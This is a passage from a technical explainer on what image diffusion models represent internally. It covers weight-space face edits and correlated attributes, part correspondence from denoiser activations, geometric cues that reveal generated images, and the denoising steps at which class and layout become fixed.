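The researchers compared these edits with two alternatives on people they had kept out of training. One was to put the attribute in the prompt, as in "chubby [v] person". The other was Concept Sliders, an earlier method that also adds a low-rank correction to the weights but learns it from contrasting text prompts. To measure whether the person remained recognisable, they compared the faces before and after the edit with FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Higher scores mean greater similarity:

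| Edit | Prompting | Concept Sliders | weights2weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Weights2weights seems to have made the requested edits, rather than scoring well here by hardly changing the face. On a CLIP measure of how well the edit matched its description, it scored higher than Concept Sliders on gender (4.13 against 3.50) and narrow eyes (0.59 against 0.01), and about the same on "chubby" (2.16 against 2.21). When narrowing the eyes, it also changed the rest of the picture less than Concept Sliders or prompting did. Twenty-five people who judged pairs of edits preferred weights2weights to Concept Sliders 71.6 per cent of the time, and to prompting 87.2 per cent of the time. The comparison with Concept Sliders is uneven, because weights2weights had tens of thousands of labelled examples and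 the sliders learned from text alone.

Another test used single photographs of 100 new people from a different collection. When the researchers fitted all the corrections to one photograph, the copy reproduced the photograph badly or drew someone else, with an identity score of 0.43. When they allowed only combinations of the first 10,000 components, the score rose to 0.64, close to the 0.69 of ordinary fine-tuning on several pictures per person. The components therefore capture much of how faces vary, including faces that weren't used to compute them. They also limit what the copy can draw, so a painting or cartoon came out as a realistic person with a similar nose or jaw, and faces with attributes that are rare in the collection came out wrong.

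The denoiser has about 8,600 weights for each of the 99,648 numbers, so the original weights must supply most of the face, as they do in textual inversion.

### Dog breeds

The researchers repeated the procedure on dogs. They generated pictures of the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet with Stable Diffusion and fine-tuned one copy of the model per breed. They then computed principal components from the 120 copies. The language model GPT-4 labelled each breed, for instance as having wavy hair or not, and linear classifiers trained on these labels gave the directions. In one example, an edit makes a small golden retriever bigger while the seed stays the same.

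The dog results are weaker evidence than the face results, because they include pictures but no scores. A classifier can separate the labels, but with only 120 copies it could fit random labels just as well, so only the edited pictures can show that a direction means something.

A label for a whole breed also includes the breed's other traits. Many wavy-haired breeds, such as spaniels and poodles, have drooping ears, so a "wavy hair" direction might lower the ears as well. One could test this by comparing the ears before and after the edit, over many seeds and for breeds that weren't used to find the direction.

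### When glasses make a face older

Haas and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with people. Their direction for glasses also made faces older, which they attribute to a correlation in the training data. A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a space has only two coordinates, one that increases with age and one that increases with glasses, and the collection holds eight faces:

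| Number of faces | Coordinates | Old | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | no | no |
| 1 | (1, −1) | yes | no |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | no | yes |

The faces with glasses average (0.5, 1) and those without average (−0.5, −1), so the difference between the averages is (1, 2). Adding this to a young face without glasses, at (−1, −1), gives (0, 1). The face now has glasses, but it is also halfway to being old.

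To correct for this, Haas and colleagues subtract the part of one direction that lies along another:

$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

In the example, the direction for age is (2, 1), and the corrected direction for glasses is $(1,2)-\tfrac45(2,1)=(-0.6,1.2)$. Moving the young face along this corrected direction until it has glasses takes it to (−2, 1), which makes it even younger. The projection removed too much because the age direction was partly a direction for glasses.

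A classifier does better here. With labels of 1 and −1, the least-squares solution for glasses has the normal $n=(0,1)$, and an edit with $\alpha=2$ moves the face from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), which adds glasses without changing the age. The classifier depends on the two exceptions, the old face without glasses and the young face with them. If every old face wore glasses and no young face did, no calculation on these data could separate the two attributes.

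Keeping too few components has the same effect. The faces in the example vary most along (1, 1), so a classifier limited to the first component could only change age and glasses together. Something similar happened when weights2weights looked for a goatee direction. With 100 components, the edit relied on cues such as skin colour, while with 10,000 it could also change the eye colour or the clothes. The paper chose 1,000 by looking at the results. Adding more copies of the model also made the directions for pairs such as "male" and "beard" less similar, presumably because a larger collection contains more exceptions.

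Haas and colleagues measured how well the projection works on real edits. They applied five directions to 100 generated faces, repeated this ten times and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed:

| Direction | Effect on its own attribute, before → after projection | Largest side effect before | Largest side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | gender, 0.31 | glasses, 0.20 |
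| Glasses | 0.32 → 0.38 | age, 0.68 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 → 0.59 | gender, 0.66 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.39 | age, 0.58 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 → 0.44 | gender, 0.66 | smile, 0.13 |

Before the projection, only the age and gender directions had their largest effect on the intended attribute. Afterwards all five did, and most side effects were much smaller. But the glasses direction now affected hats almost as much as glasses, up from an effect of only 0.14. Some of the remaining side effects could also come from CLIP, which may itself associate glasses with older people.

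Text-to-image models have similar links. Zeng and colleagues wrote descriptions of people in ten professions and compared the bottleneck activations with and without words for gender. For pilots, adding female words changed the activations more than adding male words did, by 0.047 in cosine distance. CLIP classified only 1.67 per cent of the pictures from the neutral prompts as showing women. For teachers, the difference was almost zero and 58 per cent of the pictures showed women. The relation isn't exact. Doctors had a slightly larger difference than chefs (0.017 against 0.014), but 45 per cent of the pictures of doctors showed women, compared with 12 per cent for chefs. Among gender-neutral descriptions of hairstyles, a bald head with a beard was closest to "man", and shoulder-length curls were among those closest to "woman". A hair direction from such a model is therefore likely to affect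 gender too, even if gender isn't mentioned in the search for it.

### What the labels leave out

CelebA records each attribute as present or absent, so the search assumes that the attribute varies along one straight line between two groups. This is reasonable for a smile. "Male" is more complicated, because the classifier will use anything that separates the two groups, which could include the jaw, the hair and make-up. Moving along the resulting direction changes these features together in fixed proportions. The edit can look convincing even if the model normally varies them independently.

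The investigator's choices also limit which directions are found. A classifier trained on CelebA's labels can only produce directions for those labels. Methods without labels avoid this limit at first, but they produce far more candidates than anyone publishes. With the Jacobian, ten directions at each of 50 steps would make 500 candidates, and people would tend to pick the ones they could name. Sun and colleagues use a vision-language model to do this filtering for the GAN's controls. Readers therefore can't tell from a gallery of clear edits how many other directions changed several things at once or changed nothing recognisable.

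The first principal components are better evidence of how a model organises faces, because they are the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not those directions have names. In weights2weights, the first component appears to change age, hair colour and hairstyle together, and the second changes gender and complexion. The largest differences between these copies therefore combine attributes that people name separately. Sparse autoencoders also work without labels, but they allow only a few directions to be active at a time, which is meant to make each direction easier to name.

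## Checking whether the model keeps track of the parts of a face

The directions that opened a mouth or raised the eyebrows worked on portraits where every face was in the same place, so we can't tell from them whether the denoiser keeps track of the parts themselves. If it does, its activations at a left eye should be similar to those at other left eyes, wherever the face is in the image, and different from those at right eyes.

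### Matching a point on one dog to a point on another

Semantic correspondence is the task of taking a point on one object, such as the tip of a dog's left ear, and finding the equivalent point on another. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, suspected that diffusion models learn to do this. (This is a different group from the one that developed DAAM.) Such models can turn a dog into a cat in the same pose, which seems to require information about where the dog's eyes are. Their method, DIFT (diffusion features), needs no further training. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 it works like this:

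1. Encode both photographs and add noise at level 261 out of 1,000, because the denoiser learned from noisy latents.
2. Run the denoiser once on each, with the prompt "a photo of a dog", and save the activations of the second block after the bottleneck. For a 768 × 768 photograph, these form a grid of 48 × 48 vectors with 1,280 numbers each.
3. Repeat this with eight draws of noise and average the results.
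4. Take the vector at the chosen point $p_1$ in the first photograph and find the point in the second whose vector is most similar:

$$p_2=\arg\max_{p}\;\cos\left(F_1(p_1),F_2(p)\right)$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two grids of activations, with interpolation between grid positions.

Benchmarks for this task use keypoints, points that people have marked in both photographs. A match usually counts as correct if its distance from the marked point is at most a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object, or 30 pixels for a dog 300 pixels long. SPair-71k, the most widely used benchmark, has 12,234 pairs of test photographs in 18 categories, often taken from very different viewpoints. DIFT matched 59.5 per cent of the keypoints correctly, compared with 41.4 per cent for OpenCLIP's activations. Tang and colleagues also averaged the percentage correct across images, which gave DIFT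 52.9 per cent, close to the 55.3 per cent of the best method trained on marked pairs. On a collection of bird photographs, DIFT scored 83.5 per cent.

Tang and colleagues also checked where the information comes from. With an empty prompt the score fell only to 57.6 per cent, so the word "dog" contributes little. Using the autoencoder's latent instead of the denoiser's activations lowered the score by an order of magnitude. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet without text or labels scored 52.0 per cent, while DINO, a recognition network trained on the same pictures, also without labels, scored 36.7 per cent. Tang and colleagues conjecture that denoising requires informative activations at every position, whereas the training objectives of DINO and CLIP apply to the image as a whole. They chose the layer and noise level that worked best on SPair-71k, which may have raised their score there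 a little, but they used the same settings on the birds.

### Diffusion transformers

The same method works badly on newer models. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to a few enormous entries in the activation vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, one entry averages −44.5 across the image and hardly varies from place to place, while the median is 0.21. Suppose two vectors share this entry, and their remaining entries form orthogonal vectors of length 10. Their cosine similarity is still $44.5^2/(44.5^2+10^2)\approx 0.95$, so an ear and a patch of grass would look almost identical.

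Each block of a diffusion transformer normalises its input and rescales every entry before using it. Gan and colleagues applied this same operation to the activations, set the few entries that remained unusually large to zero, and then matched points as before. These are percentages of correct keypoints on SPair-71k, with the overall figure averaged over the 18 categories:

| Activations from | All categories | Dogs | Cats |
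|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 36.0 | 39.2 | 54.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 41.0 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet diffusion model without text | 50.2 | 55.8 | 74.9 |
| DINOv2 (successor to DINO) | 55.6 | 64.6 | 71.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 | 77.7 |
| FLUX.1, after correction | 67.1 | 68.4 | 84.9 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 64.6 overall. On dogs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 did slightly worse than the model without text, perhaps because ImageNet contains so many dog breeds.

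*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) finds that the entries that interfere with matching are central to generation and can carry content from one prompt's picture to another's. So a good matching score, like a good probe score, doesn't show that the model uses the same information to generate images.

Scores rise much further when researchers train a matcher on marked keypoints. *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026) combines FLUX activations from several denoising steps and reaches 80.5 per cent per image on SPair-71k. It reaches only 58.7 per cent on SPair-U, a benchmark from *Jamais Vu* (2025) with keypoints that matchers haven't seen in training. Some of the 80.5 per cent probably reflects what the matcher learned about particular keypoints, so the lower scores from matching without this training are a better guide to the diffusion model itself.

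### Left ears and right ears

A dog's ear has a different texture from its nose, so many matches could succeed on local appearance alone. But the left and right ears look much the same, and only their position relative to the rest of the dog distinguishes them. *Telling Left from Right* (Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) therefore singles out the keypoints for which the second photograph also shows another part of the same kind, such as another paw. These make up 59.6 per cent of the keypoints in SPair-71k. DIFT's score per image fell from 52.9 per cent on all keypoints to 42.5 per cent on this subset. On a benchmark made up entirely of animals, the same comparison showed a fall from 50.3 to 34.6 per cent.

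Yet the activations contain information about which way an animal faces. Zhang and colleagues took 100 photographs of cats and compared each with generated pictures of cats in known poses. They matched the vector at each position on the photographed cat to the most similar vector in the generated picture, added up the differences between the matched vectors, and chose the pose with the smallest total. This method distinguished left-facing from right-facing cats 95.7 per cent of the time with Stable Diffusion's activations, but only 63.8 per cent of the time with DINOv2's. Because the total combines many positions, the direction can be clear even if the vector at any one paw barely reflects it.

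This information also helps with matching. Zhang and colleagues flipped or rotated the first photograph, kept the version that best fitted the second photograph, and then matched the points. They used the combined activations of Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, and also located the best match more finely. The score on the ambiguous keypoints rose from 49.3 to 56.8 per cent. When they trained a small network on top of the same activations, the score reached 82.3 per cent. *Geometry Matters* (2026), which adds explicit three-dimensional geometry to the training of a matcher, reports 70.8 per cent on the ambiguous keypoints and 73.0 per cent overall, a gap of only 2.2 points.

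A model may match the left ears of two dogs correctly while relying little on anatomy. If both dogs face the camera, their left ears are on the same side of the picture, so activations that encode position are enough to match them. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, separated cases in which position points to the correct part from those in which it points to the matching part on the other side. He isolated the component of DINOv2's activations that changes when the image is mirrored. It favoured the correct part in 86.7 per cent of the first group and 19.6 per cent of the second, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. DINOv2 is not a diffusion model, but DIFT's average scores could conceal the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that the ambiguous keypoints were more sensitive to differences in pose than keypoints in general, in every category and for every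 method they tested.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has trouble drawing such distinctions. Zhang and colleagues show failed pictures for the prompts "A cat holding up its left front paw" and "A car with the right front door open". These are only a few examples, and the text encoder may be partly to blame.

### Searching for vectors that settle on facial landmarks

DIFT needs someone to choose a point. Hedlin, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Keypoints from Pretrained Diffusion Models*, let the search find its own points on photographs of faces. They replaced the text encoder's output for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with random vectors and adjusted these until each one's attention map shrank to a small spot that followed the face. The weights stayed fixed. The loss was

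$$L=\mathbb E_n\lVert M_n(X)-G_n\rVert^2+10\;\mathbb E_n\lVert T^{-1}\left(M_n(T(X))\right)-M_n(X)\rVert^2$$

Here $M_n(X)$ is the attention map of vector $n$ for photograph $X$, and $G_n$ is a small round blob centred on the brightest point of that map. The first term is low when the map's bright area is compact, wherever it lies. $T$ randomly rotates an image by up to 15 degrees, shifts it by up to a quarter of its width and enlarges it by up to 20 per cent, and $T^{-1}$ reverses these changes. The second term is low when the bright area moves with the photograph.

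The loss has no term for eyes or mouths. It also doesn't need one to keep the vectors distinct, because the softmax divides the attention at each position among them. Two identical vectors would get equal shares, so neither could produce a sharp peak. The second term was essential. In a test on birds, removing it raised the error from 5.4 to 22.2 per cent of the image size, because the vectors could then satisfy the first term by producing peaks at fixed places in the frame.

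After 10,000 rounds, Hedlin and colleagues kept a few vectors whose spots were compact and well spread out. To compare these spots with landmarks that people had marked on CelebA faces, they used linear regression to predict each landmark's position from the positions of all the spots. With ten spots on aligned faces, the average error was 3.60% of the distance between the eyes. On faces that could be anywhere in the frame, it was 4.35% with eight spots and 5.24% with four. The best earlier method that used no marked landmarks had an error of 5.24% with eight spots. Another such method had an error of 3.46% on aligned faces but 40.82% on unaligned ones, which shows how much alignment can help a method that has learned little about faces.

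Placing one eye where the other should be would be an error of about 100 per cent, so with an average error of 4.35 per cent the method can rarely have confused the two. Learning the vectors from only 100 photographs gave an error of 5.33 per cent. So few photographs can't teach a network much about faces from scratch, so most of the structure must have been in Stable Diffusion's weights already. The result is weaker evidence about individual parts, because the regression combines all the spots. Human faces are so regular that it could predict the position of a mouth from spots on the eyes and chin, even if no vector marked the mouth.

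Applying vectors learned on one kind of picture to another kind gives some idea of how general they are. Face vectors applied to photographs of birds sometimes landed on the bird's face and sometimes failed completely, with an average error of 18.6 per cent of the image size. Vectors learned on birds did better on videos of people practising tai chi. The vectors for the front and back of a bird's head landed on the front and back of the human head. Hedlin and colleagues didn't test dogs.

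### Shadows and straight lines

All of these tests use photographs, where the anatomy and lighting are already correct. A model may recognise the parts of a scene and still arrange them in a way no camera could record. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors in generated rooms and streets. In a photograph of a room, parallel edges converge on a vanishing point, and the shadows match the positions of the lamps and windows.

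They captioned hundreds of thousands of photographs automatically and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α. Generated images can have telltale pixel patterns that are unrelated to geometry, so the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels. They then concentrated on the pictures that this classifier couldn't tell from photographs or got wrong. Three further classifiers never received the pixels. Each worked from one kind of geometric summary, which another program had extracted:

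- outlines of objects and their shadows
- straight line segments
- a perspective field, which describes how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points

The researchers scored each classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. Across all the test sets, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. On indoor scenes where the pixel classifier scored only 0.51, a classifier using only line segments scored 0.82, and on similar outdoor scenes one using perspective fields scored 0.84. The classifiers were trained on pictures generated by Kandinsky, but they also worked on pictures from the other models, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, except for DeepFloyd, which needed its own classifiers.

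In one set of indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, all three classifiers flagged 53.7 per cent as generated, and only 2.2 per cent escaped all of them. Some pictures had plausible perspective but shadows from inconsistent light sources, and others had the reverse. (These percentages don't include how often the classifiers wrongly flagged photographs.)

A high AUC shows that the geometry of generated pictures differs statistically from that of photographs, but not that it is wrong. A generator that favoured tidy rooms from a central viewpoint would also produce unusual line segments, even if each picture was geometrically perfect. The programs that extracted the shadows and lines worked from the pixels, so odd textures could have affected their output too. Sarkar and colleagues address this by mapping which regions influenced the classifiers, and in their examples these include misdirected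 shadows and distorted ceilings. This makes real errors the most likely explanation for at least part of the difference, though it would help to know how many of the flagged pictures contain an error that a person can confirm.

### Measuring a generated face

Sarkar and colleagues mention faces only in passing. They connect their results to the "notorious tendency" of face generators to draw left and right earlobes of different shapes, but they didn't measure it. Methods for measuring symmetry exist in medicine. *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery* (2025) finds 468 landmarks on a patient's photograph, draws a vertical midline halfway between the outer corners of the eyes, reflects the landmarks on one side and averages their distances from their counterparts. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026)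 scales such distances by the distance between the pupils and also compares lengths on the left ($L$) and right ($R$) by

$$S=1-\min\left(\frac{L}{R},\frac{R}{L}\right)$$

If the outer end of one eyebrow is 50 pixels from the tip of the nose and the other is 48, $S$ is 0.04.

Applying these measures to generated portraits requires a comparison with photographs of people in similar poses. Real faces are not perfectly symmetrical, so a score of zero, meaning perfect symmetry, would also be a flaw, and turning the head changes the distances measured on each side of the face. A landmark finder trained on real faces may place its points where a normal face would have them, which would hide some of the errors. The landmarks would not reveal mismatched earlobes unless they included points on the ears.

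Gaze is harder to measure. A person's line of sight deviates slightly from the axis of the eyeball, by an amount that differs from person to person. *GazeDiT* (2026) points out that a single image doesn't reveal this offset. Two people's pupils and irises can therefore look the same in a photograph even though the people are looking in different directions, so gaze estimates have some minimum error even on real photographs. Some of the apparent gaze errors in a generated face will come from this limit on measurement.

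*DiTGaze* (2025) presents a specialised diffusion model that redirects the eyes in an existing face according to explicit geometric inputs. Its average error was 6.35 degrees for the direction of the eyes and 2.35 degrees for the head. An earlier method, GazeGaussian, was slightly worse on gaze, at 6.62 degrees, and slightly better on head pose. These figures don't apply to Stable Diffusion or FLUX, which receive only a prompt, so there is no target angle to measure their error against.

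### How a model can find eyes and still mismatch ears

In the matching tests, a point can be off by a tenth of the object's size and still count as correct, so a model could pass with activations that locate an earlobe without describing its exact shape. Similarly, a rough representation of depth, like the one probes found in Stable Diffusion, is enough to put a chair in front of a wall but not to make every edge in the room converge on one point.

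The constraints also differ in how easily a network can learn them. Eyes lie above the nose in almost every upright face, and the rule is the same for everyone. The shape of a left earlobe depends on the same person's right earlobe, which is on the other side of the head and often under hair or out of view. The vanishing points of a room depend on where the camera was, so the model has to work them out for each picture and apply them across the whole image. Sarkar and colleagues think that such "tight coordination of detailed information over very long spatial scales" was beyond the generators they tested, and that more data alone would not fix this.

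The training objective is another reason to expect this. An earlobe 16 pixels across covers about 0.1 per cent of the positions in Stable Diffusion 1.5's latent, so even a badly mismatched one adds very little to the squared error. Eyes are small too, but they look similar enough across millions of photographs that the network can reduce its error on them without solving a new problem for each face. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by changing the objective.

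Two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, have activations that match parts better than those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the representation of parts has survived the change of architecture. The shadow and perspective tests used generators from about 2023, so they don't show whether FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1 still makes the same errors. Repeating those tests on pictures from the newer models would answer this for rooms and streets. For faces, one could train a network on photographs to judge whether two ears belong to the same person, then apply it to portraits from each model.

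## Finding the denoising steps at which category and layout are fixed

Stable Diffusion uses the same denoiser weights at every step, but the input changes from almost pure noise to an almost finished picture. The same activation vector can therefore correspond to different things at different steps. DIFT matches the ears of two dogs well at noise level 261 out of 1,000, when much of the picture is still visible. This result doesn't show whether the dog category is already fixed at level 900, so the experimenter has to repeat the test at steps throughout the run.

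It is useful to call a property "fixed" once a particular change made during denoising can no longer alter it. In another sense, the entire picture is fixed before the first step, because the prompt and seed determine it in the usual deterministic loop. Researchers have tried adding fresh noise, editing activations and switching the prompt, and the step at which a property appears fixed depends on which of these they used.

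### Why a face's outline comes before its details

Decoding the noisy latent after each step gives a series of images that look like a finished picture under less and less noise. In *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, Wang and Vastola (2023) also decoded the estimate of the finished latent, $\hat z_0$, at every step. For the prompt "a portrait of an aristocrat", Stable Diffusion's estimate began as a generic face-like shape. Blobs for the hair or hat and the body came next, followed by coarse facial features, colours and facial hair. The blob above the face turned into a hat, and the fine details of the face and clothes came last.

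Their explanation uses a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the training pictures form a single Gaussian cloud, which its mean $\mu$ and its covariance describe completely. The covariance records how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Its principal components $u_k$ are patterns like eigenfaces, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $u_k$. Dividing the noisy latent by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives $x=z_0+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. The best estimate of the finished picture is then

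$$\hat z_0=\mu+\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,\left[u_k\cdot(x-\mu)\right]u_k$$

At any one noise level, this is a linear operation on the difference between the noisy picture and the average. While the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is much larger than $\lambda_k$, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate stays near the average along that component. Once $\sigma^2$ is much smaller than $\lambda_k$, the fraction is close to one.

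From their solution for the whole deterministic loop, one can work out how far the estimate has moved from the average towards its final value. Along component $k$, it has covered a fraction $\sqrt{\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\sigma^2)}$ of the distance. Here are the results for two invented variances, 100 for the direction of the head and 1 for the texture of a beard:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Head direction ($\lambda=100$) | Beard texture ($\lambda=1$) |
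|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 71% | 10% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 71% |

Each property changes fastest around $\sigma=\sqrt{\lambda}$, so those that vary most across the training pictures appear first. In natural images, coarse patterns vary more than fine ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) reports that in collections of faces, gender, head direction, skin colour and background vary more than glasses or hair texture.

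Photographs don't really form a Gaussian cloud, so the formula was tested against three trained networks, one for small pictures of everyday objects, one for human faces and one for animal faces. At most noise levels, those above $\sigma=1.08$, the mean and covariance alone explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the networks' noise predictions. The formula could also replace the first 15 to 30 per cent of the steps while keeping picture quality high. Starting from the same noise as the trained network, it reproduced the colours, background, layout and shading of the face.

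These networks were small and took no prompt. For Stable Diffusion, the agreement is only qualitative. With a prompt, the relevant mean and covariance would presumably be those of pictures that fit the prompt. For "a photo of a dog", the early estimate would then resemble an average dog picture, which the denoiser could produce without representing legs or ears as parts.

### The moment a trajectory commits to a class

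A single Gaussian cloud has no separate groups, so it can't describe a choice between two kinds of picture. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, worked out when a trajectory, the series of noisy pictures in one run, commits to one of two classes. They measure time so that $\bar\alpha_t=e^{-2t}$, with large $t$ meaning more noise. If the data have covariance $C_0$, the noisy data have covariance

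$$C(t)=e^{-2t}C_0+\left(1-e^{-2t}\right)I$$

Suppose the two classes differ mainly along the first principal component, where the data have variance $\Lambda$. The noise hides the difference between the classes when its own variance, which is close to 1 at these times, matches what remains of $\Lambda$. Run in reverse, a trajectory commits to a class around the time $t_S$ at which

$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t_S=\tfrac12\log\Lambda$$

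This is the same as $\bar\alpha_t=1/\Lambda$, or $\sigma^2=\Lambda-1$. For large $\Lambda$, it almost coincides with Wang and Vastola's condition $\sigma^2=\lambda$ for the first component.

For two classes of equal size, say dogs and cats, let the average dog be at $m$ and the average cat at $-m$, with a variance of 1 in every direction within each class. If a picture has $d$ numbers and $m$ has length $\sqrt d$, then $\Lambda=d+1$ and $t_S\approx\tfrac12\log d$. Take $d=100$. Along the line through both averages, the noisy dogs centre on $10\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noisy cats on $-10\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, each with a standard deviation of 1. A trajectory at position $y$ on this line ends as a dog with probability

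$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y}}$$

To measure commitment, Biroli and colleagues copy a trajectory partway and let both copies continue with their own fresh noise. The copies end in the same class with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Averaged over all positions, this gives:

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Distance of each class from the middle | Copies in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 60% |
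| 0.01 | 1 | 78% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.09 | 3 | 99.8% |

The formula gives $\bar\alpha_t=1/101$ as the commitment point, which is in the middle of the rise. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.04$, the class is nearly certain, although noise still makes up more than 90% of the noisy picture's variance.

Biroli and colleagues then trained networks on five image collections, each with two classes, and used a classifier to identify the class of each finished copy. In all five, agreement between the copies rose from a half to one near the predicted time. For pandas and seashores, $\Lambda$ was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. The predicted threshold for $\bar\alpha_t$ therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.08, so the class of a larger picture is fixed at a higher noise level. A larger picture has more pixels that carry the same coarse difference, so the difference is visible through more noise. *Dynamical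 Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the same criterion holds for models that denoise discrete values.

Pandas and seashores probably differ in overall colour and layout, which fits the assumption about the first component. Samoyeds and Great Pyrenees must differ along components with much less variance, so using $\Lambda$ for them would put the commitment too early. A text prompt also changes the problem, because once it names a dog, mostly the breed, pose and position in the frame remain to be determined along the trajectory.

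### Adding noise to a finished picture and removing it

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, started from finished pictures instead. They added a chosen amount of noise to an ImageNet picture, denoised it with a diffusion model that used no text or class labels, and compared the result with the original. With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. Above a certain noise level, the class changed too, but parts of the original could survive in the new picture. For example, a jaguar had the paws and ears of the dog it replaced, and the armrests of a sofa had the shape of a car's headlights.

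To measure this on 10,000 pictures, they passed each original and its new version through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared the activations layer by layer. The similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply around the middle of the noise scale. The similarity in the first layers, which respond to colours and local shapes, fell gradually, and at noise levels beyond that drop it was higher than in any other layer.

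Their theory treats a picture as a tree. A class determines a few large parts, each of these determines smaller parts, and so on down to the values in the picture. At every branching, one of $v$ symbols expands into $s$ symbols by one of $m$ rules, so only a fraction $f=m/v^{s-1}$ of all possible strings can occur. An algorithm called belief propagation works backwards from noisy values to the probability of each symbol. If it gives the correct symbol an average probability $p$ at one level, the probability at the next level up is approximately

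$$F(p)=\frac{p^s+f\,\frac{m-1}{mv-1}\left(1-p^s\right)}{p^s+f\left(1-p^s\right)}$$

With $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$, the tipping point is about 0.29. Starting from 0.40, the probability rises to 0.45, 0.51 and 0.60 over the next three levels and reaches 0.99 after ten. Starting from 0.20, it falls to 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09 and ends at 0.03, the one-in-32 chance of guessing correctly. Above the tipping point, readable parts make up for unreadable ones because few combinations are possible. Below it, errors accumulate at each higher level. A little more noise at the bottom can therefore make the class at the top unrecoverable, while the probability of getting a small part right declines smoothly. This happens only if $sf<1$; here $sf=0.5$. If too many combinations are possible, the class of a large tree is lost at any noise level.

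A low-level feature in Sclocchi and colleagues' sense can be large and coarse. A patch of colour or the curve of an armrest, for example, can cover much of the frame. The surviving paws therefore need not contradict Wang and Vastola's finding that coarse properties appear first, which implies that these properties should also survive the most noise. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise notes that noise affects fine patterns first and coarse ones later, so a large patch of colour can outlast the combination of parts that made the animal a leopard.

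The exact threshold depends on the set-up. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares CLIP vectors instead of ConvNeXt activations and finds that the class changes at 0.6 to 0.7 of the noise scale.

### Predicting the layout during the first step

These experiments used models without prompts. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, examined Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts and 50 denoising steps. At the first, middle and last step, they saved what three cross-attention blocks at and near the bottleneck added to the activations. For each block and step, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a few features from a learned dictionary. They then used software to outline the objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and labelled each feature with the objects that filled the regions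 where it was active.

To predict where a dog will appear, the method looks up the labels of the most active features at each position and marks the positions whose labels are close in meaning to "dog". Tinaz and colleagues did this for the nouns in 5,000 new prompts and compared the marked regions with automatic outlines of the objects in the finished images. At the first step, before the program had removed any noise, predictions from the bottleneck had an average intersection over union of about 0.26. By the middle step the score had almost stopped rising, partly because the automatic outlines were imperfect.

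A score of 0.26 is modest. In Tang, Liu and colleagues' test of attention maps, marking the entire image as the object would have scored about 0.20. That test used different images, but 0.26 is close enough to 0.20 that the first-step result needs a baseline, such as the average position of each noun's object in other pictures. Without one, part of the score could come from common compositions, such as palm trees standing in the background.

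Still, the noise may well contain information about the layout. In Wang and Vastola's linear case, the finished picture is the average plus a filtered copy of the starting noise, so a slight chance pattern in the noise determines where things go. Tinaz and colleagues found no visible trace of the scene in the decoded estimate at this stage, whereas Wang and Vastola saw a rough outline at the first step. The prompts may explain the difference, because portraits nearly always have a face near the centre, while "several men walking on the dirt" leaves the men's positions open.

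### Moving a dog early, midway and late

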